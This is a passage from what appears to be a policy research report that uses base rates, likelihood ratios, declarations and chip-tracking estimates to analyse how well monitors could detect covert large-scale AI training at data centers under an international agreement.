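Here q is the share of innocent candidates that are training lawfully, a is the share of training that is correctly flagged, and b is the share of other work that is wrongly flagged as training. The table shows the result if an outside observer could match the rates that Rahman and Tajdari achieved with readings from the chips, which were 98.9 percent for a and 3.06 percent for b.

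| Innocent candidates that are training lawfully | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 27% |
| 50% | 51% |

The false positive rate therefore depends more on the agreement than on the sensor. If an agreement forbids nearly all training, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, q is close to zero, and recognizing training is almost enough to identify a violation. If an agreement permits large runs after a declaration, the flag will mark many lawful runs unless monitors can match them to the declarations.

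A limit on the size of each run is even harder to enforce from outside. Under a ban that starts at 10^27 FLOP, two consecutive runs of 6 × 10^26 would be legal, but a single run of 1.2 × 10^27 would not. The two smaller runs together use the same energy as the single run and can occupy the same chips for the same number of weeks. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether the second half of the work continued training the same model, which satellite images and electricity records don't show.

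## How precise can a flag be against this many candidates?

About 500 AI sites worldwide probably have more than 10 MW of IT power. If one of them hosts covert training, a flag with 90 percent sensitivity and a 5 percent false positive rate would also mark about 25 innocent sites, so only 3.5 percent of flagged sites would be covert. With 1,000 candidates, the high end of the estimate, that share would fall to 1.8 percent. A flagged site would be as likely to be covert as innocent only if the false positive rate fell to 0.18 percent with 500 candidates, or 0.09 percent with 1,000.

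The two error rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for detecting covert training from outside. The conclusions below depend mostly on the number of candidates.

### Precision at each size

The table applies this flag to the low, best and high estimates of the number of AI sites, assuming exactly one site is covert.

| AI sites above | Candidates | Innocent sites flagged | Precision | False positive rate for even odds |
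|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 200 (low) | 10 | 8.3% | 0.45% |
| 10 MW | 500 (best) | 25 | 3.5% | 0.18% |
| 10 MW | 1,000 (high) | 50 | 1.8% | 0.09% |
| 100 MW | 40 (low) | 2 | 32% | 2.3% |
| 100 MW | 90 (best) | 4.5 | 17% | 1.0% |
| 100 MW | 150 (high) | 7.5 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 1 GW | 1 (low) | 0 | 100% | any |
| 1 GW | 2 (best) | 0.05 | 95% | 90% |
| 1 GW | 4 (high) | 0.15 | 86% | 30% |

A monitor who cannot tell AI sites from ordinary data centers has to use the longer lists based on power alone. At 10 MW, precision would be 2 percent with the best estimate of 900 sites and 0.8 percent with the high estimate of 2,200. At 100 MW, it would be 9 percent with the best estimate of 180 sites and 4 percent with the high estimate of 400. At 1 GW, it would be 82 percent with the best estimate of 5 sites and 56 percent with the high estimate of 15.

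The flag's precision at 1 GW is high only because the table assumes that one site is covert. With two candidates, this assumption gives each site a 50 percent chance of being covert before any measurement. If there is only a 1 percent chance that one of them is covert, precision drops from 95 to 8 percent. The assumption also inflates precision in the other rows. If there is a 10 percent chance that one of the 500 sites above 10 MW is covert, a flagged site has a 0.4 percent chance of being covert.

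Test results can mislead for the same reason. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, describes a detector with similar error rates. Its precision is 95 percent if AI wrote half of the essays, but only 16 percent if AI wrote one in a hundred. A data center flag tested on equal numbers of covert and innocent sites would also have a precision of about 95 percent, but its precision would fall to 3.5 percent in a search of 500 sites.

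Researchers could hardly verify a false positive rate low enough to give a flag even odds of being correct. By the rule of three, they would have to test about 1,700 innocent sites without a single false positive to show that the rate is below 0.18 percent. That is more than three times the number of candidates.

### What growth does to precision

If the number of covert sites stays fixed, each doubling of the candidates roughly halves precision unless the false positive rate also halves. Precision does not change if the number of covert sites grows in proportion to the candidates. The next table shows both cases for AI sites above 100 MW, whose number has recently been doubling in a year or less.

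| Candidates | Precision with one covert site | False positive rate for even odds with one covert site | Precision if covert sites grow in step | Total flags if covert sites grow in step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 17% | 1.0% | 17% (1 covert site) | 5 |
| 180 | 9% | 0.5% | 17% (2 covert sites) | 11 |
| 360 | 5% | 0.25% | 17% (4 covert sites) | 21 |

If there is only one covert site, two more years of growth at this pace would require a flag four times as selective as today's. Even if precision stayed at 17 percent, the monitor would have four times as many flags to follow up.

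Precision falls more slowly in a search based on power alone, because the number of large data centers of all kinds takes four to five years to double at its recent rate. Precision hardly falls at all if the size threshold rises with the largest site. About 13 listed sites have at least a fifth of Colossus 2's power, and with one covert site among 13, precision is 60 percent. But a search with such a threshold would miss covert training at any smaller site.

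Assuming a fixed number of covert sites, K, makes sense if a cheating government runs one secret project. It would need one or a few sites however many data centers the world has, so K would depend on how many governments are willing to cheat. Known cases of cheating on nuclear agreements are rare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed the strongest verification system for each of three types of agreement and found at most a few known attempts at serious violations, all of which the systems detected. This record would not include undetected attempts, but nothing in it suggests that violations increase with the number of facilities.

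For violations by companies or their customers, it is better to assume that K grows in proportion to N. If each operator or tenant has some small chance of exceeding a limit, through carelessness or for profit, then twice as many sites will have about twice as many violations. Better algorithms could make K grow faster than N at a given size, since more actors would be able to train a forbidden model with the chips they already have.

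A violator who splits a run among several sites raises K, but searching for smaller sites also raises N. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimated how many clusters of each size a covert run of 10^26 FLOP would need to finish in two years, and how many sites in the United States could house a cluster of that size. The table adds the precision of the 90 percent and 5 percent flag. Parshall gives the count of 235,000 candidates directly, and the other two counts follow from the paper's inspection numbers.

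| Chips per cluster | Covert sites | Candidate sites | Candidates per covert site | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1 | 690 | 690 | 2.5% |
| 128 | 18 | 21,000 | 1,200 | 1.5% |
| 16 | 131 | 235,000 | 1,800 | 1.0% |

From the largest clusters to the smallest, the number of candidates rises 340-fold, but precision falls only by a factor of 2.5, because the violator needs 131 sites instead of one. The number of innocent sites flagged still rises from about 35 to almost 12,000.

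### Combining two signals

Odds make it easier to see what additional evidence is worth. With one covert site among 500, the odds that a randomly chosen site is covert are 1 to 499. The likelihood ratio of a flag is its sensitivity divided by its false positive rate, here 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The rule is

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

This gives odds of 18 to 499, or 0.036 to 1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 3.5 percent.

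Suppose a second signal has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 8 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. If its errors are independent of the first signal's, the two ratios multiply to 180. A site with both signals then has odds of 180 to 499, or about 0.36 to 1, a probability of 26 percent. With 1,000 candidates, the odds would be 0.18 to 1 and the probability 15 percent.

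Counting sites gives the same answer. The first signal marks 25 innocent sites, and the second marks 8 percent of those, or two. The covert site has a 72 percent chance of setting off both signals, so the monitor can expect 0.72 covert sites and two innocent ones among the sites with both signals. The 23 or so sites with only the first signal become less suspicious, because the second signal would probably have appeared if they were covert. Each now has a 0.8 percent chance of being covert.

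Requiring both signals lowers sensitivity from 90 to 72 percent. A monitor who acts on either signal would catch the covert site 98 percent of the time, but would also flag 63 innocent sites, for a precision of 1.5 percent. Wasil and colleagues compare several verification methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where the strengths of one method cover the weaknesses of another. Combining methods this way reduces missed violations if any one alarm is enough. To reduce false alarms, several methods must agree, which increases misses.

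The more candidates there are, the stronger the combined evidence must be. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) compares DNA evidence with surveillance that searches a whole population for certain attributes. A DNA match can have a likelihood ratio of around 10^12, so even if the suspect is one person among a million, the odds after a match are about a million to one that the DNA is the suspect's. Population-wide surveillance has much smaller likelihood ratios, so most of the people it flags are innocent.

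The paper's test is the number of false matches to expect in the whole population. A match is convincing if that number is far below one, and most matches are false if it is far above one. A flag with a 5 percent false positive rate would produce an expected 25 false matches among 500 candidates. The two independent signals together would still produce two, so a match on both falls short of even odds of being real. Adding a third independent signal with a ratio of 3 would be just enough to pass even odds.

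### When two signals share a cause

Likelihood ratios multiply only if the signals' errors are independent. Suppose that 20 of the 25 innocent sites with the first signal share an industrial design, perhaps dense halls with large chillers and a constant load, that also sets off the second. The second signal can still have a false positive rate of 8 percent over all innocent sites, so testing it alone would give a likelihood ratio of 10. Among sites that already have the first signal, however, it marks innocent and covert sites at the same rate, 80 percent, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it doesn't help tell them apart.

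| Innocent sites with both signals | Second signal's ratio among sites with the first | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (independent errors) | 10 | 26% |
| 5 | 4 | 13% |
| 10 | 2 | 7% |
| 20 | 1 | 3.5% |

Adding more signals of the same kind does not help, because the 20 innocent sites stay on the list if the design also sets off a third and a fourth signal. Testing each signal separately would not reveal this problem, so researchers have to test all of them on the same innocent sites and count how often they give false alarms together.

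Some combinations of signals are more likely to share errors than others. Visible cooling units and a thermal image both depend on the cooling system, so both may wrongly flag a site with unusually strong cooling for its purpose. An employee's report of forbidden training would be wrong for different reasons, so multiplying its likelihood ratio by the others is more likely to be valid.

Measurements from a power grid show that even unrelated loads can be correlated. Parshall considers whether simultaneous changes at several electricity meters could reveal clusters working on the same run. In one week on the California Institute of Technology campus, sudden load changes in neighboring buildings occurred within two seconds of each other 1,773 times, compared with about 995 expected if the buildings were independent. If the two signals above coincided at innocent sites 1.8 times as often as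 expected, their combined ratio would fall from 180 to about 100, and precision from 26 to 17 percent. The coincidence counts come from appendices that Parshall says are AI-written, so they need checking against the original recordings.

Permitted computing can also produce several signs of training at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for the rhythm of training in a data center's total power draw. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between computing, which takes more power, and exchanging results, which takes less. In five-minute recordings, the detector found at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, and it wrongly flagged 1 percent of recordings without a large training run.

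A likelihood ratio of 96 is much better than 18, but it comes from simulated data centers, and the method needs a meter on the site's power supply. Kimpson and colleagues point out that other loads, such as inference on large batches of stored requests, could have a similar rhythm. Batch inference may also keep chips busy around the clock, so a site that does it could trigger both this detector and a flag for high, steady power use.

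### Screening the same sites again

A monitor would probably screen all candidates regularly, since covert training can start at any time. The effect of repeated screening depends on whether the false flags fall on the same sites each time. The table assumes monthly screening of 500 candidates with the original flag.

| | Errors independent each month | Errors always at the same sites |
|---|---|---|
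| Innocent sites flagged in the first month | 25 | 25 |
| Different innocent sites flagged within a year | 229 | 25 |
| Innocent sites flagged in all of the first three months | 0.06 | 25 |
| Precision if three flags in a row are required | 92% | about 3% |

If the errors are independent and the monitor investigates every flag, it will investigate nearly half of all innocent sites during the year. But independence also lets the monitor filter out most false flags by waiting for three in a row. An innocent site has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of three consecutive flags, while the covert site has a 73 percent chance. However, a 90-day training run would be finishing by the time the third flag arrived.

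If the errors persist, waiting does not improve precision, because the same 25 sites come up every month. The monitor can investigate them once and then concentrate on newly flagged sites. This keeps the workload small, but a site that was innocent when investigated could begin covert training later, and its flag would look the same as before.

Some errors are likely to persist and others to vary between checks, and the persistent ones matter most for precision. If 20 of the 25 false flags fall on the same data centers every time and the other five move between data centers, requiring three flags in a row removes the five but leaves precision at 3.5 percent.

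Whether to investigate every alarm or accumulate evidence first matters more when measurements are frequent. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so Kimpson and colleagues' detector would produce about three false alarms per site per day, or 1,440 a day at 500 sites. They therefore also tested a rule that adds up evidence across periods and raises an alarm only when the total passes a limit. They set the limit so that no more than 0.1 percent of innocent sites should trigger an alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the rule raised three false alarms.

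The benefit depends on letting the evidence accumulate. At the simulated rate, a monitor who restarted the test every morning at 500 sites would get about 270 false alarms a year. Running the test without restarts should produce at most 0.5 false alarms in total, if errors are independent from one period to the next. Kimpson and colleagues warn that errors may not be independent at a real data center, where a persistent background could cause correlated false alarms over weeks.

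Parshall's appendices show that calculated false-alarm rates can be far too low. A standard statistical test, applied to real recordings from a campus power line, should have raised false alarms in 0.12 of 120 hours. It raised them in 37 to 110, because it assumed that the normal pattern of electricity use was the same every hour. Parshall then set the alarm limits from each meter's history, aiming for one false alarm a day, and most of the tests came within a factor of two of that.

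One false alarm a day may be tolerable from a single meter, but the United States has about 200,000 feeders, the local power lines that leave substations. With one meter on each feeder, that rate would produce about six million false alarms a month. Reducing the national total to one a month would require a false alarm rate about six million times lower.

### Is low precision harmless if follow-up is cheap?

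A flag with 3.5 percent precision can still save a lot of work. Visiting about 26 flagged sites gives a monitor a 90 percent chance of finding the covert one, which would otherwise take visits to 450 of the 500 sites, chosen at random. If each visit reliably shows whether a site is running covert training, the false flags lead only to 25 unnecessary visits.

Finding nothing can still be reassuring. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that one of the 500 sites is covert. If the monitor visits every flagged site and finds no covert training, that chance falls to 9 percent, assuming visits never miss it. The remaining doubt comes from the flag's 10 percent chance of missing the covert site, which doesn't depend on precision. If a visit recognizes covert training only half the time, the chance falls only to 35 percent.

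Low precision is therefore tolerable when the monitor can check every flag. A second satellite image of 26 sites is easy to get, and a government searching its own territory can also make many visits. Parshall compares the work with that of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which makes about 30,000 workplace inspections a year. For the covert run split among 131 clusters of 16 chips, about 2,650 random inspections a year would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 13 such clusters, so the same chance would require about 24,000 inspections a year.

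Data from Parshall's paper also let us estimate the precision of a real flag, a nearly constant electrical load. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kW on average, roughly what a 16-chip cluster needs. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kW, six had an average load above 90 percent of their peak in a typical month. If the same share of the 943,000 buildings passed that threshold, the flag would mark about 7,100 innocent buildings. Even if it also caught all 131 clusters, its precision would be 1.8 percent. Inspectors could still visit every flagged building using about a quarter of the safety agency's yearly capacity.

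The result is sensitive to the sample, which was not random. In a simulation of the country's commercial buildings, only about 0.0015 percent of those averaging at least 50 kW had such a constant load. At that rate, about 14 buildings would be wrongly flagged, and precision would be 90 percent.

Electricity companies accept many false alarms when they search for stolen power. According to figures collected in Parshall's appendices, the Spanish company Endesa made about 428,000 inspections in 2024 and found 71,000 cases of fraud, a success rate of 17 percent. CenterPoint, in Texas, confirmed theft in 50 to 60 percent of its field visits. These rates are much higher than 3.5 percent mainly because theft is common. They show how many false alarms companies tolerate when each one wastes a technician's visit, but the companies are inspecting their own customers and need no foreign government's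 permission.

Permission to inspect is the scarcer resource in an international search. Baker describes how nuclear inspectors identify suspect sites from intelligence tips and their own information, then investigate them. They do this much more often in countries that have accepted an additional agreement, which sets a lower political bar for such inspections. How many flagged sites inspectors can follow up therefore depends on the treaty as well as the budget.

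Negotiators in the 1963 nuclear test ban talks proposed quotas of three and seven inspections a year. With quotas that small, the number of false flags largely determines whether the monitor finds the covert site. The table assumes that the monitor picks flagged sites at random.

| Search | Sites flagged | Chance of finding the covert site with 3 visits | With 7 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 AI sites above 10 MW, one signal | 26 | 10% | 24% |
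| 500 AI sites above 10 MW, two independent signals | 3 | about 70% | 72% |
| 90 AI sites above 100 MW, one signal | 5 | about 50% | about 90% |

Seven visits that find nothing among 26 flagged sites also provide little reassurance. If the chance that a covert site exists was 50 percent before the visits, it is still 43 percent after them.

Acting on a flag without checking it is a different matter, because the innocent sites then bear the cost. Such action is worthwhile on average only if

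benefit of acting against a covert site / cost of acting against an innocent one > innocent sites flagged / covert sites flagged

With 500 candidates and one signal, the ratio on the right-hand side is 28. A second independent signal lowers it to 2.8, while having only 90 candidates and one signal gives about 5. A ratio of 28 may be acceptable for a request for more information, which puts little burden on an innocent operator. Cutting off a site's power or imposing sanctions would be hard to justify at that ratio.

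A flag that takes little effort to produce can still have serious consequences if someone else decides what to do with it. Sacramento's electricity company gave the police lists of customers with high power use to help them find illegal cannabis farms. According to filings in a lawsuit against the company, cited in Parshall's appendices, the threshold for high use fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. Lowering the threshold takes the company almost no effort, but it exposes more innocent customers to a police investigation.

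Accusations against whole countries are even less reliable than accusations against sites. Suppose a country has 40 candidate sites, all innocent, and the flag's errors are independent. A single screening has an 87 percent chance of flagging at least one of them. If one of the 40 were covert, the chance would be 99 percent. The likelihood ratio for the country is therefore only 1.13, compared with 18 for a single site. Punishing countries on this basis would also deter few of them, because breaking the agreement would raise a country's risk of punishment by less than 12 percentage points.

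## How far can declarations and chip records shorten the list?

If states declare where their data centers are, a monitor can shorten the list of candidates before using any sensor. Suppose states have declared 470 of 500 candidates and the monitor has confirmed those declarations. A search for an undeclared facility then covers only the other 30. If one of the 30 is covert, a flag with 90 percent sensitivity and a 5 percent false positive rate has a precision of 38 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for all 500.

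With the same error rates as before, the flag still marks 0.9 covert sites on average, but the number of innocent sites it marks falls from about 25 to 1.45 (5 percent of 29). The table shows how precision changes as states declare more sites.

| Declared and confirmed | Unexplained | Innocent sites flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 25 | 3.5% |
| 250 | 250 | 12 | 6.7% |
| 400 | 100 | 5 | 15% |
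| 470 | 30 | 1.5 | 38% |
| 490 | 10 | 0.5 | 67% |

The last declarations help the most. Explaining the first 250 sites raises precision, the share of flagged sites that are covert, by only about three percentage points. Precision does not reach 50% until 481 sites are explained.

Requiring declarations also makes violations easier to recognize. If states must declare every site above the size threshold, an undeclared one breaks the agreement whatever its chips are computing. The monitor only has to show that the building is an AI data center, which is much easier than showing that it hosts forbidden training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests also treating a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation.

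### When the example is too optimistic

The 38 percent figure holds only if the covert site is among the 30 unexplained ones. A violator could instead declare a building truthfully and run the forbidden training there. If there is a 50 percent chance of that, the precision of a flag on the unexplained sites falls to 23 percent.

Matching the declarations to the monitor's list can also fail, for example if a state declares a campus as one site and the monitor has listed its buildings separately. If nine declared sites stay unmatched, 39 sites are unexplained and precision falls from 38 to 32 percent.

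The covert site must also be on the monitor's list. Declaring data centers would not help to find a cluster inside a factory, because the factory would not be on a list of data centers. Parshall's 235,000 possible American hosts for a 16-chip cluster already exclude declared data centers and cryptocurrency mines, and each uses more than five times as much power as the cluster. Some could hide as many as 20,000 chips drawing about 30 MW.

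### Forbidden runs inside declared sites

Declarations do not shorten the list in a search for a forbidden run inside a declared site, because the declared sites are the candidates. If one of the 470 sites hosts such a run, the flag also marks about 23 sites that do not, and a flagged site has a 3.7 percent chance of being the one that does.

If states moved the chips from the 470 sites into 50, the precision of this search would rise to 27 percent. Only one of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared includes such consolidation.

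Operators could also declare what their chips have been doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as "compute accounting". The operator keeps a record of the chips' work, lets a verifier check it, and shows that too little unrecorded chip time remains for a violation. The lower the limit on training compute, the more complete the record must be. A site with 100,000 H100e has 36.5 million chip-days a year. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^27 FLOP needs 14.4 million of them, so a record that verifiably covers more than 61 percent of the chip time rules it out. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 144,000 chip-days, so the record must cover 99.6 percent to rule it out.

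### Declarations in nuclear arms control

Nuclear agreements have relied on declarations for decades. According to Baker, states in the nonproliferation treaties must report the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory, and inspectors regularly check these reports. Baker suggests that states could accept a similar duty for AI, even though data center locations may be sensitive. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

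Baker also outlines how inspectors could verify a state's account of its AI chips. They would look for attempts to move chips to undeclared locations, operate them there, or tamper with chips at known locations.

The international nuclear inspection system originally concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably. All the weapons programs that the early system missed were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. But a monitor that has confirmed 470 declared data centers still has to look for undeclared ones.

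*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats finding hidden data centers, or large, scattered collections of chips, as a separate task from accounting for the known ones. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence agencies can help with both.

Baker recommends starting with an incomplete verification system that has the authority to close its gaps quickly when governments want to. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, inspectors at first covered only research reactors, and later all of a state's nuclear facilities.

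### Why track chips instead of buildings?

A registry could list chips as well as buildings. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations, and six would track chip production.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives three reasons to concentrate on chips, besides the difficulty of detecting covert data centers. First, training across several sites lets many small data centers act as one large one. Second, chips are closer than buildings to the activity that an agreement regulates. Third, chips come from a narrow supply chain that monitors can watch.

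The last reason is probably the strongest. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Counting chips as they leave a few factories is easier than looking for them later in hundreds of data centers.

The monitor would first have to locate the existing chips, through declarations and visits to data centers, and then make sure they stay where they are, which cameras could do now. In the future, chips could also report their own locations by answering signals from servers around the world, since a quick answer shows that the chip is near the server. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

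If monitors follow every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock cannot grow, so the search for hidden sites is largely a one-time task. The hidden share of the world's computing capacity also shrinks as the total grows. Two million hidden H100e would be 5 percent of today's 40 million, but only 0.7 percent after two more years of growth at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year. The hidden chips could still perform the same training runs, so their shrinking share does not help to enforce a fixed limit in FLOP.

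### How many chips have a known owner?

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to check how much of the world's chip stock has a known owner. Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten speak of chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count of H100e at the end of 2025. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners as a group, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder too, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

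Chipmakers have since sold enough chips to double the total to 40 million H100e. If the shares are unchanged, about 31 million H100e have a named owner and 9 million do not, including 2 million that would be hard to trace.

Epoch AI (2026) estimates the largest companies' purchases from Nvidia's statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending, not by tracking individual chips. Nvidia has said several times, for example, that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. The unaccounted million is a small difference between large estimates, so a 5 percent error in the world total would be as large as the million itself. The actual uncertainty is much greater, since today's total could be from 27 to 60 million. A registry of serial numbers would not have this problem.

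Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't tell us where it is. The sites in Epoch AI's tracker contain an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If 78 percent has a named owner, then at least 32 percent has a named owner but is not at any listed site. Companies could reveal where most of this capacity is by declaring their sites.

### What the remainder could fill

Dividing the number of unaccounted chips by the number of chips per site gives the largest possible number of hidden sites, just as dividing the world's whole stock gave the largest possible number of all sites. The next table shows the results for several numbers of unaccounted chips. The last column shows how long all these chips together would take to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP at 40 percent utilization.

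| Remainder | H100e | Most sites with 10,000 H100e | Most sites with 100,000 H100e | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaccounted for at the end of 2025 | 1 million | 100 | 10 | 14 days |
| The same share of today's stock | 2 million | 200 | 20 | 7 days |
| All chips without a named owner today | 9 million | 900 | 90 | under 2 days |

Based on the tracker alone, there could be 160 to 200 unlisted sites with 100,000 H100e each. If only 2 million H100e are actually unaccounted for, at most 20 of those sites could also be hidden from the chip records.

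The remainder also limits the size of the largest hidden site, but the limit is too high to be very useful. A single site with 2 million H100e would be larger than Colossus 2, would need at least 1.7 GW with the same chips, and would be extremely difficult to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten consider even 100,000 H100e difficult to conceal, but do not rule it out.

For small training runs, the chip records leave far too many possible sites. Two million H100e could fill 1,250 sites of 1,600 H100e, and each site could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

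### An unknown owner is not necessarily hiding

Most chips without a named owner probably belong to organizations that have not published their purchases. Private companies and universities often have no reason to, and a small cloud provider may be well known to its customers without appearing in Epoch AI's figures. The owner of the chips can also be unclear when the site itself is publicly known, as with VNET's site in Ulanqab.

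Some owners hide their chips to avoid US export controls, not to conceal AI training. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, so smuggled chips alone could make up much of the unaccounted million. The buyers may be using them for ordinary commercial work.

Large buyers can also have obscure owners. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. That is enough to buy roughly 100,000 chips at the prices Epoch AI assumes for recent models. C4ADS found a complex network of owners who may have ties to China. Such ties could matter for export controls, but they do not show what the chips are computing.

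A missing owner's name is weak evidence even in the best case for the monitor, where a covert site never has a named owner. At the end of 2025, about 17 percent of the world's data center capacity was in a category that combines small and unknown owners. If the same share of innocent sites lacks a named owner, the likelihood ratio is about 6. If one site in 500 is covert, a missing name then raises the probability that a given site is covert from 0.2 to 1.2 percent.

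### How much could a covert project hide?

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes an agreement built on this kind of accounting. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centers that both sides can audit.

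The scenario's supplement estimates that China could hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with 80 percent confidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement and both countries acted competently. The estimate covers what China could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, so American agencies might still strongly suspect one. With today's stock, that would be 40,000 to 560,000 H100e, enough to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in a year at the low end and 26 days at the high end.

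Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, summarizes the result as 98.5 percent of existing chips found and 1.5 percent hidden. It concludes that the United States could be confident of auditing at least 98.5 percent of China's chips. That does not follow if the 1.5 percent is a share of the world's chips. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity, so 1.5 percent of the world total would be about 15 percent of China's. At today's totals, the hidden chips would amount to 600,000 H100e if the 1.5 percent is a share of the world's capacity, or 60,000 if it is a share of China's.

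In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The scenario's creators think a project of this size would very probably be detected eventually, and they are more confident if better lie detectors and ways of verifying AI work become available by 2040.

They also think a hidden project would progress slowly because it would have so little computing capacity. According to Astral Codex Ten, the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. But the same 500,000 H100e could exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP in a month, so whether a remainder of this size is acceptable depends on the agreement.

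### Gaps in the records

An agreement between only the United States and China would leave many sites undeclared. About 18 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, or 7 million H100e, is in other countries. That is enough for up to 70 sites with 100,000 H100e each. Military and intelligence sites may also be missing if the agreement exempts them. Every undeclared lawful site stays on the list of unexplained sites and can be falsely flagged.

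Chips that a country makes itself are harder to count than imported ones. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers without dividing them among companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the country's total an unanswered question and tries to estimate it both by counting the chips China has obtained and by working out how many its AI models need. Without a reliable total, a monitor cannot tell whether a declaration is complete. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. If the true figure were 10 percent higher, the uncounted 120,000 H100e could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in four months.

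Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such factories are too large and complex. The operator of a known factory could still report fewer chips than it makes, so several proposals include factory inspections.

Epoch AI's sales data also leave out chips sold before 2022, including early sales of the A100, the H100's predecessor, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. These older chips add little to the world total and could hardly support a run of 10^27 FLOP, but they matter more for lower limits. An A100 performs 3.12 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second, about 16 percent of an H100's 8-bit speed, so about 10,000 of them could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Italy's Leonardo supercomputer alone has more than 10,000 A100s.
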